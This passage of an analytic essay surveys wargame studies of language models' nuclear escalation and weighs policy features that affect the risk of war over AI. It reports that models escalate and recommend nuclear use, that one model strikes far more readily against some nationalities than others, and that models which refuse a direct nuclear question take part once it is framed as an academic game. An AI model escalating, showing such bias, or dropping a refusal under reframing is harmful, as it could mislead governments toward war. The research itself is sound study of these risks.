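The best-known experiments with language models are from 2024 and used systems that are now far out of date. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some produced justifications based on the benefits of striking first, but the experiment did not vary those benefits, so it mainly measured a general tendency to escalate.

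*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. Without the comparison with people, nobody could tell whether a model is unusually warlike or the scenario would push almost anyone to fight.

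A larger study found much calmer behavior than Payne's. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI put questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 crisis scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They recommended nuclear threats more often, from 8 to 22 percent of the time depending on the model.

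GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference arises because a game gives a player many chances to use nuclear weapons, while a single question gives only one. Payne's games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 20 percent of games that long, but GPT-5.2 used them in all eight of its games with deadlines. The rest of the difference must come largely from how the two studies set up the decision, including Payne's deadlines and his rule that the side that escalates further gains ground.

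Jensen and colleagues also tested how models respond to a threat to the state's survival by adding one sentence saying that survival was at stake and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. Together, the sentences raised the share of nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. The sentences did not say that waiting would be fatal, so the result concerns danger in general. It also doesn't show whether the models responded to the danger or to the mention of a nuclear strike.

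The only test so far of the models of late 2026 is small and informal. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) told models that they led a country at war whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians with a missile. They could prevent this only by destroying the missile battery, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Grok, Mistral, GPT and Kimi struck most of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 trials when the civilians were Chinese or Iranian, in 21 when they belonged to a fictional country, and in none when they were American.

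Fitoussi then had Sonnet 5.5 play both sides of the same confrontation. As the United States, it attacked China in 10 of 12 trials, and as China it never attacked the United States. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. If two governments took advice from Sonnet 5.5, it could encourage one to strike first much more than the other, even though both had described the same situation. But the test provides little evidence about fear, because the enemy's attack and the success of the strike were both certain. Leaders in a real crisis would have to guess at both.

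### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. They conclude that nobody knows what causes AI escalation. It could be the text the models learned from, the training that followed, the briefing or the rules of the game. Changing only the model, or only the rules, would help to separate these possibilities.

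Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a dispute between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and asked for the next move. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear attack, but all nine took part when the prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's willingness to attack in a simulation may thus result partly from treating the scenario as a game in which nobody will die.

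A model can give different answers to the same prompt. In the CSIS and Scale AI study, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single dramatic game is therefore poor evidence of what a model usually does. Payne's 21 games covered seven scenarios and three models, so his accounts of each model's "personality" in a given scenario rest on very few games.

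The umpire can also cause escalation. In an open-ended game, players describe what they want to do, and the umpire decides whether it works and how others react. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns about games in which a language model is the umpire. If a player orders a naval patrol and the umpire reports that it has sunk a submarine, the umpire has started the war that follows. Models may also stop playing their roles faithfully, and a government could use a simulation to make a decision it had already made look like the result of analysis. Matlin concludes that no such game should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a documented safety case that outsiders can check.

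Wargames with human players have some of the same faults. Designers want something to happen in the few hours they have, so they write scenarios in which the crisis escalates. The players know that the crisis will end when the session does. A real president might spend those hours trying to find out whether the other side wanted to talk, but a scripted opponent may not offer that option.

### Mechanisms, not probabilities

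Strategists have argued over what games can teach since they began developing the theory of surprise attack. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and economists studied deterrence with formal models, while its social scientists preferred political games in which experts had to use their judgment. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how the formal approach came to dominate American thinking about nuclear strategy. But someone has to supply the values in a formula like Ellsberg's, and a game can show how players arrive at those values and what else they consider.

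Defenders of such games can value them even if they don't predict how often crises lead to war. In Chupilkin's basic version, 65 percent of games ended in war, but that figure applies only to the four models and one set of payoffs used. Comparing versions of the game is more useful, because only one feature changed at a time. Chupilkin presents the models as a cheap way to check whether a theoretical mechanism works as expected and to generate hypotheses that researchers can then examine in history or in experiments with people.

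Payne makes a similar case but insists on calibration, meaning that researchers must first establish where models reason like people and where they do not. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) makes a start on this by comparing models with American graduate students who had played four political simulations, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. The students, however, were far removed from the cabinet ministers who would make such decisions in a real crisis.

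These games have a more immediate use for governments that plan to let AI systems advise them. GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline is weak evidence about how a president would act, but it is a good reason to test any AI adviser under a deadline before relying on it. Matlin considers such stress tests the proper use of open-ended wargames today. The tests would have to use the same model version, instructions and sources of information that officials would use in a crisis. A dangerous recommendation would reveal a fault to fix, but passing the test would not prove that the system was safe.

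## Which features of AI deployment raise or lower the risk

Nobody can say how likely an AI crisis is to end in war, but governments and companies can make such a crisis more or less dangerous. They decide how well to protect their data centers, how much to disclose about their progress, and which decisions to leave to machines. These choices affect how much a state would gain by attacking first, how much it fears a rival's future strength, and how much time its leaders have to think. A choice that eases one of these pressures can make another worse.

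### Whether weapons and data centers can survive an attack

If a country's nuclear forces can survive a first strike, its leaders can wait out an alarm and its rivals gain little by attacking. Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, expects this protection to last even if one side has superintelligence. The evidence for this feature is better than for any other, because nuclear powers have faced each other for more than seventy years and none has tried to disarm another, though they may have had other reasons for holding back.

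Data centers that can survive an attack should discourage preventive strikes, because such strikes would achieve less. In another chapter, Karl Mueller compares this protection with two other ways to avert an attack on an AI project, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival.

A country can protect its projects by hiding them, hardening them and keeping spare capacity. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can still target whatever is left exposed, such as a power station, a chip factory or a senior researcher. Protection also does little to deter cheap attacks. If success would be worth 100 times what a hacking operation costs, the operation is worth trying at any chance of success above 1 percent.

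Retaliation may be the cheaper option for the United States and China, since they already have the forces to carry it out. But a threat to answer minor sabotage with war is hard to believe, and it won't deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. A government can make its threat more believable by announcing exactly what would trigger retaliation, but the rival then learns how far it can safely go.

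Reassurance works by making peace more attractive to a rival, rather than by deterring an attack. Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. Sharing technology could ease that fear, but it could also improve the rival's ability to attack. A country could leave its data centers exposed to show that it does not plan to dominate, but this would make them harder to protect. Mueller is most positive about measures that frighten nobody, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing cyberattacks.

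Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, AGI Rideout, built around resilience. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The main objection, which Mueller himself raised a year earlier, is the cost. Private companies own most of the industry, and they will resist giving up efficiency to guard against an attack they do not expect.

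Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that, in the long run, countries compete on what they gain from AI minus what they lose to accidents, misuse and disruption, so resilience could be an advantage in itself. This is a better argument for government subsidies for resilience than for voluntary spending by companies, because a company that has to beat a competitor this year can't wait for a long-run benefit.

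### How visible progress is

In Powell's model of preventive war, shifts in power simply happen. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out that most large and rapid shifts come from military programs that a government decides to start. If a rival can see the program and would rather fight than live with the result, the government expects an attack and does not start the program. War becomes possible when the government might be able to keep the program secret.

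A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a state would gain 10 from having a secret weapon, and its rival would lose 10. The state would lose 1 by building it. A preventive attack would stop the project, but the attacker would lose 4 and the victim 10, whether or not the victim was building anything. The rival attacks any project it discovers, and must decide whether to attack when it finds nothing. The table shows how often each side would take a risk once neither could do better by changing its behavior.

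| Chance of discovering a secret project | Chance that the state builds | Chance that the rival attacks without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 90% |
| 20% | 45% | 83% |
| 40% | 53% | 50% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

If the chance of discovery were 20 percent, a state that expected to be attacked only if its rival found evidence would gain an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5 by building. The rival knows this, so finding nothing does not reassure it. If the chance of discovery is above 45 percent, the state would lose on average by building, so the rival has no reason to attack.

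Below that level, 60 percent of the attacks without evidence hit a state that has built nothing, because the rival is willing to attack once it thinks the chance of a hidden project is 40 percent. If an attack reduced the rival's payoff by 1 instead of 4, the share would be 90 percent. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion more generally: the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active program to build weapons of mass destruction.

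In the model, visible progress makes preventive attacks less likely, but this result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that the rival would rather fight than let its opponent have the new weapon. A nuclear power facing another nuclear power may not, and then its threat to attack would not deter its opponent. The second is that the government being watched can stop the project. AI progress comes largely from companies that sell to ordinary customers, and a government may be unable or unwilling to halt it.

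Openness can reassure a rival by showing that no dangerous project exists. But if there is such a project and it will not stop, openness can show the rival roughly when it will fall behind, and so how long it has left to act, and perhaps which buildings to attack. Before 1914, Germany similarly knew that Russia's armaments program was due for completion by 1917.

### Long ambiguity or a fast race

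Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether faster progress would reduce the risk. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell what their rivals have or how they would use it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

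Kreps would shorten this period by moving quickly and disclosing enough information, such as test results and the amount of computing used in training, for rivals to follow. Once AGI existed, it could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. Governments that compared these forecasts might misread each other less often, even if they kept the systems secret.

Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. He reports that companies now give outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if other companies do. The Cold War superpowers had years to work out deterrence and ways of talking to each other, but the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A government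 that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might strike on incomplete information.

Kreps wants both speed and openness, so the dispute is partly about whether a fast race can be an open one. She admits that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. Her historical evidence is also ambiguous. After 1962 the superpowers learned more about each other from satellites, but they also built more nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Either change could explain why later crises were less dangerous.

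On present forecasts, Brundage has a stronger case than Kreps, who assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If the forecasts of November 2026 are right and AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, the ambiguous period will be short anyway. Going even faster would shorten it only slightly and would take away time that governments need to prepare. Much of the uncertainty would also remain after AGI arrived, because a rival would still not know how the other side's armed forces were using it.

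### Checking an agreement

Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, with inspectors to verify compliance. Large data centers are hard to hide, a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and a chip can do only so many calculations per second. Inspectors could therefore compare the computing a country's chips were capable of with the computing it reported. The unreported computing, which Brundage calls "dark compute", could still be large. If a country accounted for 95 percent of the running time of a million chips, the rest would equal 50,000 chips working full time.

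Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same book, doubt that inspections modeled on those of the nuclear industry would work for the most capable AI models. A visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces. But to learn what an AI model was for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

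*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and monitors would check the declarations against records from the chips. The agreement would only give each country some warning of what the other was doing, without requiring either to slow down.

Even this would require a political decision about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The inspections were meant for cases where seismographs could not distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

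Daley mainly warns that solving one problem of verification can make another worse. More access gives inspectors more confidence but exposes more secrets. Better AI analysis catches more cheating, but it also lets a rival infer more from the same records. Daley also notes that a country expecting a lasting monopoly has no reason to warn its rivals. An agreement would thus be hardest to reach when a rival had the strongest motive to attack.

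Enforcement could create dangers of its own. Brundage suggests trade penalties, remote off-switches in chips and, in extreme cases, military action by a coalition. He distinguishes such action from an ordinary preemptive strike because it would respond to the violation of a clear rule. The country under attack might not care about the difference. If Washington controlled the off-switches, it could cripple Chinese data centers without a military attack, which would give China a strong reason to buy its chips elsewhere. Brundage acknowledges that the switches would need careful design to be safe for their users.

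### How suddenly capability jumps

Powell's model clearly implies that a sudden jump in AI's military value would strengthen the motive for preventive war, but nobody knows how suddenly that value will grow.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to come through "a thousand incremental steps" rather than a single leap, and to reach some fields well before others. Scientists will still have to validate discoveries, and factories will have to make the products. He therefore worries less about one country suddenly disarming another than about a growing number of smaller dangers, such as new pathogens, attacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that cause harm without anyone telling them to.

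Mazarr proposes a four-part strategy as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI industry more resilient. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of nuclear deterrence backwards. In his view, the Cold War did not turn into open war between the superpowers because neither side could gain from a first strike, rather than because each constantly threatened to launch one.

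The main objection is that the strategy suits a gradual transition much better than a sudden one. If AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves within months, a promise made years earlier might not reassure a government about to become defenseless. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough between countries that trust each other so little, and relies on resilience to absorb a shock. But a rival could mistake the investment he recommends for an attempt to win the race.

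So far AI has improved through frequent releases, as Mazarr would expect. But people did much of the research behind those releases, so the pace so far is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research itself. Governments will also act on what they expect of AI. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's power to transform warfare, although he notes that companies looking for investors have good reason to oversell it.

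### How long a lead lasts

As one country's lead in AI grows, it has more to protect and its rival has more to fear. But a short lead increases the pressure to skip safety tests, at least in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

The best available measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which their makers keep private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026, Barry reported a wider gap in cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model in that field was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

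None of these figures directly measures the gap between the United States and China. Ergo, for example, is American and trails further behind than Kimi, which is Chinese. The result also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Chinese and American officials could therefore look at the same models and disagree about which country had time to spare.

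A lead can also become more valuable without getting longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If it doubled every 2.2 months, the same lag would let them complete tasks four times as long. A government comfortable with a steady lag of a few months might therefore become alarmed if AI research sped up.

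At present these leads are shorter than the time most armed forces need to buy and field a new system, so it is doubtful that they are worth a war. They also do little to protect the leader from a cyberattack, because a country half a year behind can still do serious damage. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

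### Whether governments can go back on their decisions

A rival has less reason to treat a government's preparations as final if the government can withdraw them. The tsar's cancellation of general mobilization on 29 July 1914 kept a settlement possible for another day. But a rival may not be able to see that a military AI system is off, so turning one off may be less reassuring than sending soldiers home. The evidence that reversibility lowers the risk is mostly reasoning like this, because no government has yet tried to calm a crisis by withdrawing AI.

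A promise, however, is more reassuring when a government can't easily take it back. Patell and Guest look for ways to make an American promise of restraint credible. Some are costly signals, which work because a bluffing government would be unwilling to send them. They give the example of mobilization, which shows that a country is willing to make sacrifices but also puts it in a better position to fight. A signal of restraint would have to be just as costly without adding to the threat.

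Patell and Guest identify two reasons why it is difficult for the United States to make a promise that an adversary can rely on. First, the temptation to break it would grow with American power. If a government would lose 5 by breaking a promise, it will keep the promise when it could gain 3 by breaking it, but not when it could gain 50. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it. Second, governments change. One president may make a promise sincerely and the next may disregard it, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking faith with an adversary.

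The most convincing alternative would be to make the threat impossible to carry out, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". The most effective mechanisms they discuss are the most speculative, and some depend on technology that does not exist. Their simpler proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that tell AI models how to behave. A company or government could rewrite such a document, so it would reassure a rival only while the rival trusted that company or government.

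Imperfect reassurance might still prevent a war, because a rival would already be unsure about the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders thought there was a 60 percent chance that AI could give a country a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get that advantage, and a 60 percent chance that it would use the advantage to destroy China's independence. The combined chance would be about 22 percent. If American promises halved the last of the three figures, the combined chance would fall to about 11 percent. That is below the threshold for striking of about 13 percent in the earlier example, where a strike had an 80 percent chance of working and a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. In that case, a promise that China only half believed would be enough to prevent a strike.

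### Whether civilian and military systems look different

Jervis thought the security dilemma was worse when outsiders could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Vaynman and Volpe worry that AI will make it harder to tell military equipment from civilian equipment. A drone that monitors crops can scout a battlefield after minor changes, and a cargo ship that sails without a crew could carry missiles without looking any different. A rival that can't tell military from civilian uses may treat every commercial advance as a military one. This already happens to some extent. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military writers linked AlphaGo, a Google program that plays the board game Go, to American state power.

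Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would keep military AI distinct from civilian AI. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware and record how they reached each decision. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy its military technology.

Vaynman and Volpe's main precedent is the rocket. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. Neither government did this to help arms control, and Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join a cartel for equally self-interested reasons. American chemical firms, for example, accepted the treaty banning chemical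 weapons partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were left out of it.

A watermark can identify a military AI system, but its absence doesn't prove that a system is civilian, because a government planning a surprise would leave it off. Separating military from civilian AI would also be expensive, because armed forces increasingly buy AI from the companies that serve the public. The Pentagon, for example, has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

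Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a cartel is possible only if being first to AGI does not let a country eliminate its adversaries, if disguising weapons brings little advantage, and if the rules do not expose company secrets. A cartel might therefore reduce everyday suspicion between the United States and China, but it would be unlikely to survive a widespread belief that the winner of the race would dominate the loser.

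### Whether a person must approve the use of force

A rule that a person must approve each use of force mainly reduces the risk from false alarms and flash wars. But it helps only if that person has enough time and a separate source of information.

Removing the person from the decision to retaliate can strengthen deterrence. Leaders may hesitate to carry out a threat that would also hurt their own side, and their rivals may count on that hesitation. Mueller notes that automatic retaliation is the ultimate way to make such a threat believable, as in the doomsday machine imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn. But a false alarm could set off the same retaliation.

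Brundage sees human oversight as one of the easier subjects for the United States and China to agree on, since neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. Both countries have already affirmed it for the decision to use nuclear weapons. With autonomous boats and drones, a rival would find it very hard to check from outside whether a person was approving each shot. Requiring human approval can therefore protect a country from its own machines much more reliably than it can reassure a rival.

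### The features compared

Nuclear survivability is the only feature for which the evidence includes a long record of real crises. The evidence for the other features consists of models, precedents from older technologies and a few incidents.

| Feature | Effect on the risk | Strength of evidence | Closest counterpart in 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces can survive an attack | Lowers it, because striking first gains little and leaders can wait out an alarm | Strong | None |
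| Data centers can survive an attack | Lowers it by making preventive strikes less useful, but a rival may see a bid for dominance | Weak | The forts of Liège, which Germany planned to seize before Belgium was ready |
| Progress is visible | Lowers it if the threat of attack can stop a project; may raise it if the project will go ahead anyway | Moderate in theory, weak for AI | Russia's armaments program, which Germany knew was due by 1917 |
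| Capability jumps suddenly | Raises it by strengthening the motive for preventive war | Moderate in theory, weak for AI | None as sudden; Russia's growth took years |
| A lead lasts a long time | Raises the motive for preventive war, but may reduce the pressure to skip tests | Moderate on the size of current leads, weak on how governments would react | The two or three years in which Moltke thought Germany could still win |
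| Governments can reverse deployment | Lowers it in a crisis if the rival can see the reversal | Weak | The tsar's cancellation of general mobilization on 29 July |
| Civilian and military systems look different | Lowers it by reducing suspicion of commercial progress | Weak | Railways, which carried both trade and troops |
| A person must approve the use of force | Lowers the risk from false alarms and clashes between machines, but may make threats of retaliation less believable | Moderate for nuclear warnings, weak for other weapons | The rulers and ministers who had to authorize mobilization |
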